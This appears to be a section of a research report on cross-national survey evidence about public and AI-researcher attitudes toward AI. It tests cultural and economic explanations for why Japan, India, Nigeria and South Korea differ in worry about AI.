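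The 2026 AI Monitor figures allow a rough estimate of how much reluctance to agree with survey statements lowers Japan's reported nervousness. Japanese agreement was below the 32-country average on each of ten other statements, by a mean of about 12 points. On nervousness it was 19 points below. If reluctance to agree accounts for 12 of those points, seven are left for culture or anything else to explain. The remainder could be larger, because some of the gaps on the other ten statements must reflect real differences, such as low trust in companies to protect personal data (30% in Japan, 47% on average).

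The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* used 2024 Ipsos figures to ask why Japanese opinion is so "strikingly pessimistic" compared with the rest of Asia. The foundation looked mainly at hopes about AI, while advocates of the robot-friendly thesis look at fears. Japanese respondents rarely agree with either hopeful or fearful statements, so the surveys can support both the view that Japan is pessimistic about AI and the view that it is calm.

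After allowing for these habits, Japanese people still seem less worried than Americans. They scored lower on all four measures: nervousness in the AI Monitor, concern in Pew's survey, and concern and fear in the Google survey. The gap ranges from 33 points for nervousness to seven for fear, and it is smallest in the question formats that answering habits can affect least.

### Warmth and close relationships

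Japan's low fear of AI does not come with much enthusiasm for it. In the AI Monitor, 47% of Japanese respondents said AI products excite them, compared with an average of 51%, and 50% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 55%. In the Google survey, half of Japanese respondents had little or no interest in learning about AI, the highest share of the 21 countries and about twice the average. A third said they would not be open to using AI more even if they grew more confident with it, about the same share as in the United States.

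A robot-friendly public should like AI companions more than other kinds of AI, since Astro Boy and Doraemon are companions. But only 11% of Japanese respondents were very or extremely excited about AI companions. Japanese excitement was low for most uses of AI, but companions still did worse than shopping and scheduling assistants (19%), tutors for children and students (18%) and medical diagnosis (25%). Japanese opinion of companions was lukewarm rather than hostile, as only 14% were "not excited at all" about them, compared with 36% of Americans.

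A Japanese-language poll gives little sign that people expect intimacy with machines. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports that 24.9% thought more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65.1% did not. About 30% agreed in every age group under 60. People aged 60 and over make up roughly two-fifths of Japanese adults, so only about one in six of them must have agreed. The generation that grew up with *Astro Boy* is therefore the least likely to expect this. Some of those who agreed may dread the prospect rather than welcome it.

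Japanese people's use of AI fits the thesis better than their stated views do. Among Japanese people who had used AI in the past year, 56% had asked it for advice on a personal or professional problem and 33% had used it to save time on a task. In the United States, the figures were 27% and 54%. Japanese users were also more likely than American users to have turned to AI for companionship or support (30% compared with 12%).

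These percentages cover only the 46% of Japanese respondents who had used AI, the lowest share in the survey. Early users of a technology may be unusually fond of it. Japanese users were also no more likely to seek advice than users in the average country, so the American figure is the outlier.

A government survey of 1,442 generative AI users in February 2026 found signs of the same closeness. More than half trusted generative AI, and young users were more likely than average to trust its advice on relationships, according to *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026), a report from Japan's Consumer Commission (消費者委員会). The thesis doesn't explain why young users would be more trusting, and young people are also the heaviest users of chatbots in many countries with no Shinto tradition.

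In the AI Monitor, 42% of Japanese respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, while only 28% trusted people not to. This is weak evidence that Japanese culture is unusually warm toward AI, because the gap was much larger in Brazil, a mostly Christian country, where 57% trusted AI and 31% trusted people.

People may feel differently about machines with bodies. The International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes, asked adults in 29 countries how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Overall, 57% were uncomfortable with the car and about half with the operation. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that Japanese respondents were consistently more comfortable with both. This is the best recent evidence for the thesis, because both questions are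 about trusting a machine with one's life.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Bautista and colleagues counted only answers of 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 as uncomfortable, so a country where many people chose 5 out of habit would look at ease. Second, only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was among individuals in the same country.

Even so, a small share of variation can allow large gaps. In the type of model that Bautista and colleagues used, the share of variation between countries is

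share = σ² ÷ (σ² + 3.29)

where σ is the spread of countries on the model's scale (log-odds) and 3.29 is the fixed variation among individuals. A share of 7% gives a σ of about 0.5. If 57% of people are uncomfortable in a typical country, then a country two such steps below it would have about 33%. So national culture could still matter a good deal for Japan's average, though it would be a poor guide to what any one Japanese person thinks.

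### Robot studies before ChatGPT

Researchers had doubts about the thesis long before chatbots became popular. Many of them used the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which the Japanese psychologist Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed. Its 14 statements cover dealing with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots with emotions. The statements about society come closest to a loss-of-control question, because one of them is that robots will dominate society.

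Bartneck, Suzuki, Kanda and colleagues gave the scale to 467 people in seven countries for *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude towards Robots* (2007). Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, which directly contradicts the thesis. If Japanese participants preferred middle answers, that could have hidden some warmth towards robots, but it would have hidden some dislike too. The sample was far from representative of any country, and about half of it came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts.

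*Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at one American and one Japanese university using a timed sorting task, which avoids rating scales. People respond faster in this task when two things they associate with each other share a key. Both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, as the thesis would suggest, but this had not produced warmer associations. University staff are not typical of the general public, but that limitation applies equally to both samples.

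*Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, 2015) offers some support for the thesis. In its small online survey of people in their twenties and fifties, British respondents felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese respondents did. The contrast with Bartneck's results suggests that the answer depends on which Western country is compared with Japan, and on whether the robot looks like a pet dog or a person.

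National polling from the same period found little enthusiasm for robots at work. The Japan Times (2018) reported a Pew survey in which 89% of Japanese respondents thought robots and computers would probably or definitely take over most human work. If that happened, 83% expected inequality to get worse and 74% expected people to have trouble finding jobs, while only 35% expected new, better-paid jobs. But 74% also thought the economy would become more efficient, the highest share of any country in the survey.

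### Rival explanations

Low awareness of AI seems unlikely to explain Japan's low fear, since 53% of Japanese adults told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of 25 countries. Among those under 35, it was 77%. Japan did have the lowest share in the AI Monitor who said they understood AI, at 48%, but people there are evidently hesitant to say so, which may be partly modesty. When asked more concretely whether they knew which products use AI, 44% in Japan said yes, the same as in the United States.

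Low use is harder to judge because estimates of it differ. The science journalist 小岩井 (2026) cites a government survey from the winter of 2024 to 2025 in which 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% of Americans. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found a similar gap in private use among workers (31% and 69%). But in the Google survey, use of generative AI was 42% in Japan and 40% in the United States. Ipsos recruited its American sample from a randomly selected panel and its Japanese sample from ordinary online panels, which may have raised the Japanese figure relative to the American one.

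Even if very few Japanese people use AI, this could either raise or lower their fear of it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that people without experience of a technology may see it as less useful or more risky, which would make Japan more nervous than other countries. But people may also feel unaffected by something they don't use, which would explain why neither nervousness nor excitement is high. In the Google survey, 32% of Japanese respondents said AI was having no impact on the way people work, compared with 8% of Americans. In the AI Monitor, however, more Japanese people (45%) than Americans (36%) said AI products had already profoundly changed their daily lives, so feeling unaffected cannot be the full explanation either.

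Japan is ageing and short of workers, which could make machines seem like help rather than competition. The shortage may explain why the government and employers welcome AI, but there is little sign that it reassures workers. JILPT's *ＡＩの職場導入による働き方への影響等に関する調査（労働者 Webアンケート）結果* (2025), a report from Japan's labour policy institute, mentions relief from labour shortages among the benefits people hope AI will bring. If this explained Japan's low fear, Japanese workers should worry less about losing their jobs than workers elsewhere. But Hiring Lab found that workers in Japan and the United States both expected generative AI to replace 20% to 30% of jobs within five to ten years. According to the OECD, workers in Japanese companies that had adopted AI seemed more concerned about job losses than their counterparts abroad, although more Japanese AI users expected it to create jobs than to destroy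 them.

Japanese news may also cover AI catastrophe less than English-language news does. Pew measured how much people had heard about AI, but not what they had heard. *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026), a Japanese study of how the public sees AI's risks, found that more people saw AI's development as mainly positive than as mainly negative. The most common worry was that AI would bring risks nobody had anticipated. People who had read detailed accounts of AI escaping human control might well name that danger instead, so the result is consistent with little exposure to the debate. But an unforeseen risk could also be a catastrophe, and the study doesn't show how many people had that in mind. Counting articles about AI causing human extinction in Japanese and British newspapers would test the difference in coverage more directly.

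Tanibe also found that people who imagined AI as following fixed rules were more worried about unforeseen risks, while people who found AI familiar were more comfortable letting it learn from personal data. This could offer the thesis some support, since a robot with a spirit is the opposite of a machine that only follows rules. But familiarity probably reassures people in other countries too.

### What survives of the thesis

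None of these surveys tests whether a robot-friendly culture makes people in Japan less afraid of AI catastrophe. No Japanese-language poll appears to have asked a national sample whether AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control. The gap extends beyond Japan. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) was almost absent from the research. Only 6% of the studies covered Japan. Friendly feelings about household robots would be weak evidence in any case, because a person could mourn a broken Aibo and still think that an AI system far more capable than humans would be dangerous.

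The broad claim that Japanese people do not fear AI because their culture has taught them to love robots does not fit the evidence. Much of the low fear disappears when surveys use a different answer format, Japanese excitement about AI is below average, and the people most exposed to postwar robot comics are the least inclined to expect AI to replace friends and family. Two of the three cross-national robot studies found Japanese people less warm toward robots than the stereotype suggests.

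Japan may be robot-friendly in a narrower sense. Japanese people seem more comfortable than most with machines that drive them or operate on them, and Japanese AI users are readier than American ones to take their problems to a chatbot. Religion or fiction could be the reason, but neither is necessary. South Korea, which has no Shinto tradition and a large Christian minority, is also more comfortable than most with both kinds of machine, and fewer people there than in Japan were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey (16%). Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) found that majorities in most of the Asian publics it surveyed considered AI good for society, despite their very different religions.

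Comparing people within Japan would be more informative than further comparisons with the West. Pollsters could ask the same people whether they believe objects can have spirits, which robot stories they grew up with, and how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. If a robot-friendly culture explains low fear, believers and fans of robot stories should be less afraid than other Japanese people of the same age and education. If they are just as afraid, Japanese worry must be low because of something both groups share.

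## India, Nigeria and South Korea: does economic optimism explain the differences?

If economic optimism shapes opinion, people should worry less about AI where they expect it to bring growth, and more where they already live comfortably and fear losing what they have. Pew Research Center's surveys give this idea some support. In Pew's 2026 results, Lippert found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, which Pew defines using World Bank categories as those with a gross national income above roughly $14,000 per person a year.

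In 2025, Pew Research Center found only a small difference between high-income and middle-income countries. The median share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 36% in the 16 high-income countries surveyed and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. The share varied far more within each group, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy among high-income countries, and from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil among middle-income countries. Part of the five-point gap is because more people in poorer countries gave no answer. Excluding them everywhere reduces the gap to about four points.

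| Pew, 2025 | Had heard nothing about AI | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | No answer | Leaning towards concern (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 70% |
| Brazil | 30% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| Japan | 11% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 56% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| India | 35% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 52% |
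| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 47% |

The last column excludes people who gave no answer and counts half of the middle group as leaning towards concern. In Japan and the United States, this method roughly reproduced the results of a survey with no middle option, but it may not do so elsewhere.

People in richer countries also tend to have heard more about AI. Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between economic output per person and the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about it (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). This may have given people in rich countries more reasons to worry, but the correlation in the same survey between having heard a lot and being mainly concerned is only about 0.36. About half of adults in Germany and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 22% in Brazil, yet Brazilians were much more concerned.

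Within countries, wealthier people tend to worry less, the reverse of the pattern between countries. Pew Research Center found that people with less education and those who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be mainly concerned, and in the Ipsos AI Monitor the highest earners were the least nervous. Wealth by itself is therefore unlikely to cause worry by giving people more to lose. People in rich countries may worry more because of something else those countries share, such as slow growth or a belief that the next generation will be worse off.

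Fear of losing jobs to AI is also greater in poorer countries. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports net scores for concern about AI-driven job losses from an international survey. Low-income economies scored +7, middle-income 0 and high-income −20. India scored +40 and Sweden −44. Financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs.

This seems to conflict with Pew's finding, which Southern reported, that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. Both can be true, because expecting job losses is different from fearing them. A Swede may think AI will cut jobs but count on savings and unemployment benefits, whereas an Indian worker without either may fear a much smaller risk.

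### Protecting or changing the status quo

Ipsos argues that dividing countries into established and emerging economies is too simple. It thinks nervous publics want to protect the status quo, while excited publics want to change it. Many people around the world think their country's systems are broken, and Ipsos suggests that some see technology as a shortcut to fixing them and getting ahead.

The main evidence for the economic explanation is that in countries where many people are excited about AI, excitement is closely associated with a belief that AI will improve the national economy. But either could cause the other. Someone who likes AI for other reasons, such as enjoying a chatbot, will probably also say it will help the economy. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would also raise both figures. A better test would compare worry about AI with expectations unrelated to AI, such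 as whether people think their family will be better off in five years.

The belief that the economy is rigged correlates much less with the expectation that AI will improve it, which weakens Ipsos's argument that people welcome AI as a way around broken systems. If they did, those who think their system is most unfair should have the highest hopes that AI will help. Elsewhere, Ipsos uses the same belief to explain why Americans are suspicious of AI. The belief could make people hopeful in one country and wary in another, but some other difference between the countries would then have to explain why.

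The regional averages in the AI Monitor suggest that the theory explains excitement better than worry. In Asia-Pacific countries, 64% of people were excited and 52% were nervous. The figures were 56% and 47% in Latin America, 39% and 50% in Europe, and 29% and 65% in North America. Latin Americans were much more excited than Europeans but only three points less nervous. Only North Americans were unusually nervous, and the wish to protect a comfortable life is hardly stronger there than in Europe.

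### Nigeria: high hopes among people online

Public First asked people in eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam) whether AI would make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson report that Nigeria had the highest net share of positive answers, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada had the most negative results. Zhang and Johnson say that optimism in developing countries is often linked to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunities, as the economic explanation predicts.

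The gap has grown as opinion in some rich countries has become more negative. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans told Public First in 2024 that AI would make society better and 34% that it would make it worse. By 2026 those figures were 31% and 40%. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, optimists led by four points in 2025 and pessimists led by 13 points in 2026. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that net positive feeling among Britons of the same age fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Belief in AI's benefits for society remained widespread in both India, which is poor, and Singapore, which is very rich.

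Pew found less enthusiasm in Nigeria. In its 2025 face-to-face interviews, 24% of Nigerians were mainly concerned about AI, 20% were mainly excited, and 20% did not answer. The 2026 figures appear in a Russian news summary, APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Nigeria was the only one of 37 countries where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. The share who were mainly excited had risen to 25%, above the share who were mainly concerned.

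The Nigerian results still fit the economic explanation, since the country with the best expectations for jobs also has little concern. But the optimism Pew measured is too modest to show that Nigerians are overwhelmingly enthusiastic about AI, because nearly half either expected no large effect on jobs or had no opinion.

Other surveys give much higher figures, probably because they reach different people. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 92% of Nigerians called AI tools important in their daily lives, compared with 36% of Britons. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, collected those figures in August and September 2025 in a survey of 61,316 people in 32 countries. A few months earlier, 32% of Nigerians had told Pew that they had heard nothing at all about AI. Even if everyone else considered AI tools important, the national figure would be only 68%. Some people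 may have used AI without knowing the name, and others may have learned about it in the meantime, but the main reason for the gap is most likely that the FII Institute's sample included few people who had never heard of AI.

News Express' *Nigeria ranks number one in global AI excitement list* reports that about 77% of Nigerian internet users are excited about AI. The figure says nothing about the rest of the population. A simple formula shows how far a survey of this kind can differ from national opinion:

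error = share of people left out × (result among people reached − result among people left out)

Suppose that half of Nigerian adults use the internet and that only 20% of the others are excited about AI. The error would be 0.5 × (77 − 20), or 28.5 points, and the true national figure would be 48.5%. Interviewing more internet users would not reduce the error, because neither the share of adults who are offline nor the gap in excitement between the two groups depends on sample size.

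The error from online sampling also depends on the question. People who are almost constantly online are more likely than others to be excited about AI, so an online sample should overstate excitement. The effect on worry is less clear. Pew's results by education and internet use suggest that online samples understate worry, but people who have never heard of AI are not worried about it, and including them would lower the national figure.

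Weighting by age, sex and education only partly corrects this, because a retired farmer who joins an online panel probably knows more about technology than one who doesn't. For the survey Google commissioned, Ipsos used both panels and river sampling in India, Nigeria and South Korea. River sampling invites people to take a survey while they are browsing a website, so it reaches people who have never joined a panel, but only if they are online. Face-to-face interviewers can reach people who are offline.

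Nigeria is also a test of the exposure explanation. English is the official language and the main language of the national press, so educated Nigerians can follow the same debate as Britons or Canadians. If that debate made people worry, Nigerians who are online should be among the most worried people in Africa, but they seem to be very enthusiastic. However, these surveys measured general sentiment, and people who are enthusiastic about AI tools may still fear losing control of more powerful systems.

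### India: more worried or less?

India can rank among the most or the least worried countries, depending on the survey. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 63% of Indian respondents were nervous about AI, more than in Britain, and 79% were excited about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, the second-lowest share among 25 countries.

The difference between the questions could account for nearly all of this. Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, and 63% of its Indian respondents said they were nervous while 79% said they were excited, so at least 42% must have said both. Most of these people would probably tell Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, as 39% of Pew's Indian respondents did. At most 21% of the Ipsos respondents can have been nervous without being excited. They would be the most likely to tell Pew that they were mainly concerned, as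 19% of its Indian respondents did. The close match must be partly luck, because the two firms interviewed different kinds of people more than a year apart, but it shows that the same public could produce both results.

If Pew had not offered its Indian respondents a middle option between concern and excitement, the 39% who chose it would have had to choose one or the other, and the share who were mainly concerned could have been anywhere from 19% to 58%. India would be among the least concerned countries in the world at 19%, and close to Canada and Australia at 58%.

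How the firms reached people also matters. Ipsos surveyed Indians online, and 96% of them either agreed or disagreed that AI made them nervous. Pew interviewed Indians in person, and 35% of them had heard nothing about AI, while 26% gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. An interviewer can accept silence or "I don't know", but an online form often requires an answer before showing the next page. Excluding people who gave Pew no answer raises the share of Indians who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26%. That is still lower than in any of the other countries except South Korea and Israel, so missing answers explain only part of India's low rank.

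Face-to-face interviews can also distort results, because people talking to a stranger may soften their opinions or give the answer that sounds most respectable. Nobody knows whether the respectable answer here would be worry or enthusiasm. A survey firm could find out by randomly assigning Indian internet users to answer the same question either online or in person with an interviewer.

Polls about work suggest that Indians' fear of AI is real. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Indian adults who use the internet agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States. Young Indians agreed strongly. A tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the Indian figure, but India's high score for concern about job losses in The Express Tribune also suggests that the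 fear is real.

Indians can believe that AI will help their country's economy, as most respondents in the AI Monitor did, and also that it will take their job. To fit the Indian results, the economic explanation has to distinguish at least two attitudes, one about the nation and one about the household, instead of treating hope as a single attitude. Hope for the nation may lead people to call AI exciting or good for society, while fear for their household may make them nervous.

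### South Korea: rich, pessimistic about jobs and calm

South Korea's low level of worry is harder to explain economically than India's or Nigeria's. South Korea is as rich as much of Western Europe, so people there have a lot to lose, yet it had the lowest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. Income alone therefore cannot explain national differences in worry.

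Expectations about jobs can't explain the South Korean result either. In Pew's 2026 survey, according to APN, 76% of both South Koreans and Australians expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, the highest share in any of the 37 countries. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), followed by Australians (52%). Despite this similar pessimism, 53% of Australians were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, while in South Korea the share was smaller than the 21% who were mainly excited.

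South Koreans' preference for middle answers exaggerates this gap. In 2025, 61% of them said they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in the survey, compared with 38% of Australians. If half of the middle group leaned towards concern in both countries, about 47% of South Koreans and 68% of Australians would be on the concerned side. That 21-point gap is still large for two countries with such similar expectations about jobs.

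The interview method may have contributed to the difference, since Pew telephoned South Koreans in 2025 but surveyed Australians online. People on the telephone have to remember the options, which may push some of them towards a safe middle answer. But Pew also telephoned people in Italy, Greece and Canada, where 45% to 50% were mainly concerned, so telephone interviewing alone does not produce low levels of concern.

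South Korean enthusiasm in the AI Monitor is probably genuine too. Ipsos found that 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI products and 67% thought these products had more benefits than drawbacks. A general habit of agreeing with survey statements would have raised agreement on other questions as well, but only 35% trusted people not to discriminate and 36% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, both well below the international average.

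The economic explanation could still hold if people judge growth separately from jobs. South Korean companies make much of the world's computer memory, which AI data centres need in large quantities. People there may reasonably expect AI to make the country richer while reducing employment and widening inequality. Their hope for the national economy would then have to affect their worry about catastrophe more than fear for their own households does, as it may in India. But this explanation was made to fit the facts, and it predicts that Americans should be hopeful too, since the leading AI companies are in the United States.

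Memory of fast growth might explain the differences between countries better than current income does. Many older South Koreans, like older Chinese people, grew up poor and became prosperous as technology spread. Japan's growth slowed in the 1990s, which could explain why people there are less excited about AI than South Koreans are. If memory of growth does matter, South Koreans who lived through the boom should be more optimistic about AI than those who didn't, once researchers allow for the usual differences between old and young.

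South Koreans may also be less concerned because they have had limited exposure to the debate. In 2025 only 21% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Japan, and another 21% had heard nothing. Among South Koreans aged 50 and over, 6% had heard a lot. These figures are surprisingly low for one of the world's most connected countries, where 75% told Ipsos a year later that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives. Perhaps South Koreans set a higher standard for "a lot". If they really do hear less about AI, their low concern would fit the exposure explanation, but Japan doesn't fit it, because awareness there is high and concern is low.

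### Does economic hope lower fear of catastrophe?

Hope and worry about AI are only loosely related across countries. In the 2026 AI Monitor, the correlation across 32 countries between the share of people who were excited and the share who were nervous was about −0.16, which is close to no relationship. Without the six English-speaking countries it was about 0.29, meaning that the more excited countries were, if anything, slightly more nervous. People's habit of agreeing with survey statements probably pushes this figure up by raising both answers at once, and could be hiding a real tendency for hope to reduce fear. Even so, nervousness can be widespread where hopes are high, as in India and Thailand.

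Changes over time give a similar result. Between 2025 and 2026, nervousness in Thailand rose by nine points, while excitement rose only from 76% to 77%. In China, both rose. The way people in a country tend to answer surveys should change little from year to year, so it is less likely to have caused these changes.

Brazil was the fourth most positive of the 15 countries in the Public First poll about what AI would do for society, but in Pew's 2026 survey 52% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the same share as in the United States. Brazilians may expect AI to benefit society and still dislike what it is doing to their own work or news.

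People who have already benefited from AI can also worry about it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG workplace survey, 73% of respondents reported benefits from AI and 79% were concerned about negative outcomes, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. At least 52% therefore both reported benefits and had concerns. The negative outcomes included cybersecurity risks, misinformation and loss of human contact, which are far less severe than extinction.

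Economic hope could still reduce fear of catastrophe indirectly. People often judge the risks of a technology by how much they like it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who expects a raise because of AI may dismiss a warning about extinction without thinking about it, even though the raise has no bearing on whether the warning is right. If many people reason this way, economic optimism would reduce the worry they report in surveys about extinction as well as about AI in general.

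American trends give little sign of this. Hope that AI would improve society fell by eight points between 2024 and 2026, but in YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race hardly changed between April 2023 and spring 2026. If hope had a strong effect on fear of extinction, a fall of this size should have noticeably increased that fear. However, the two series come from different firms and begin a year apart, and other events could have offset the effect of falling hope.

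For poorer countries, the most relevant evidence is Public First's 15-country survey, in which loss of human control was among the most common fears. Just over a third of respondents put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Zhang and Johnson do not report what percentage of respondents feared losing control, either overall or by country.

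The 15-country average cannot show whether Nigerians and Indians share this fear. If 40% of people in the eight advanced economies and 20% in the seven emerging ones feared a loss of control, the average would be about 31%. It would be the same if about 31% of people in every country had this fear. Economic hope might be reducing fear of catastrophe in the first case, but plainly not in the second. Dahlkamp reports that Americans' top concerns were misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. Fear of losing control therefore does not seem to be the main reason the United States is so much more pessimistic than Nigeria.

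Public First could answer much of this question with the survey responses it already has. Within each country, it could compare how often people who expect AI to improve society and people who expect it to do harm mention a loss of control. If optimistic Nigerians mentioned it much less than pessimistic Nigerians of the same age and education, and the same was true in other countries, then optimism probably reduces the fear, or a lack of fear makes people more optimistic. If both groups mentioned it equally often, Nigeria's high hopes for society would not indicate whether people there fear losing control of AI.

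## Do AI researchers in different countries disagree?

Canadians may worry more about AI than Chinese people do because they have heard different arguments about it. One way to test this is to compare AI researchers, who read many of the same papers, mostly in English, and publish in the same places wherever they grew up. If researchers from Asia were less worried than researchers from North America, and the gap were as large as it is among the general public, then hearing different arguments would be an unlikely cause, and upbringing would look more important.

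The test is imperfect. A researcher can read hundreds of papers on topics such as image recognition without meeting an argument about human extinction. People also choose to work on AI, presumably because they like it, so researchers everywhere may be more favourable to it than the public in their own countries. That could narrow the gaps between countries even if information made no difference.

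### Few researchers name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers so far. A team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

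Respondents worked in 92 countries. Of those who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 29% in the European Union, 11% in Britain and 8%, or about 300 people, in China. The total for low- and middle-income countries implies roughly 100 respondents in India. All other rich countries, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, had only about 500 to 600 respondents combined. The questionnaire was available only in English.

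Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey by Britain's national statistics office, 28% of the British public saw more risks.

The UCL team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. It sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) was outside the top ten, as Karanam, the main coder, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

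Catastrophe ranks low partly because the team put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories, although a lasting loss of human control is also a form of AI catastrophe. The three categories add up to 8.4%, which would put catastrophe just behind misinformation. The true figure is probably lower, because some answers may fall into two of the categories and some worries about control concern today's systems.

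These results reveal little about national differences. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers based in Britain did not differ markedly from the rest on any major issue, but did not break down the worries by country. None of the 13 main findings listed for the full report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concerns differences between countries.

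Even a breakdown by country would show only large differences. If 3.4% of the 300 researchers in China named existential risk, that would be about ten people. The margin of error for a comparison with the United States would be about 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference between 1% and 5%, but not between 2.5% and 4%.

### Forecasts by region

Two older surveys, both run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, do compare regions. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 people who responded, in May and June 2016, estimated how likely it was that, by various dates, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

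The combined forecast of respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for respondents from North America. For China and the United States, the countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The regional gap remained after Grace and colleagues allowed for gender, seniority, citations and question format.

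The same respondents from Asia and North America hardly disagreed about some specific jobs. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over 10 years, but for shop assistants, respondents from Asia expected it in 10 years and those from North America in 20. The gap therefore seems to come more from different guesses about the distant future than from different views of current technology.

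Both surveys classify respondents by the region where they studied as undergraduates. A graduate of a Beijing university who works in California counts as Asian, and Grace and colleagues note that many of their Asian respondents had left Asia. This measure suits a test of upbringing, but it cannot show the effect of living and working in China. "Asia" also combines countries whose publics differ widely, such as India and Japan. About 30% of the 2016 respondents, or roughly 120 people, had studied in Asia. Neither survey's report states how many respondents worked in China, Japan or South Korea.

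*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 with researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses. People who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap was 44 years in 2016. It is smaller here partly because the comparison is with all other regions, and partly because the overall forecast had moved from 45 years away to 24.

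The format of the question affected forecasts more than region did. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that such machines would exist by a given year, and their combined forecast was 34 years. The others named the year by which a given probability would be reached, and their combined forecast was 17 years. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so they should not have caused the regional gap. But such a large effect suggests that few researchers have a firm date in mind.

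The 2023 survey also asked how good or bad human-level machines would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes. Separately, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to the definition of AI catastrophe.

| Median probability, 2023 | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Studied elsewhere |
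|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcome | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, asked directly | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

Researchers who had studied in Asia were more hopeful, but no less worried about catastrophe. When asked about catastrophe directly, their median answer was twice as high as that of the North Americans and Europeans. It should have been lower if they resembled the public in China, Japan and South Korea.

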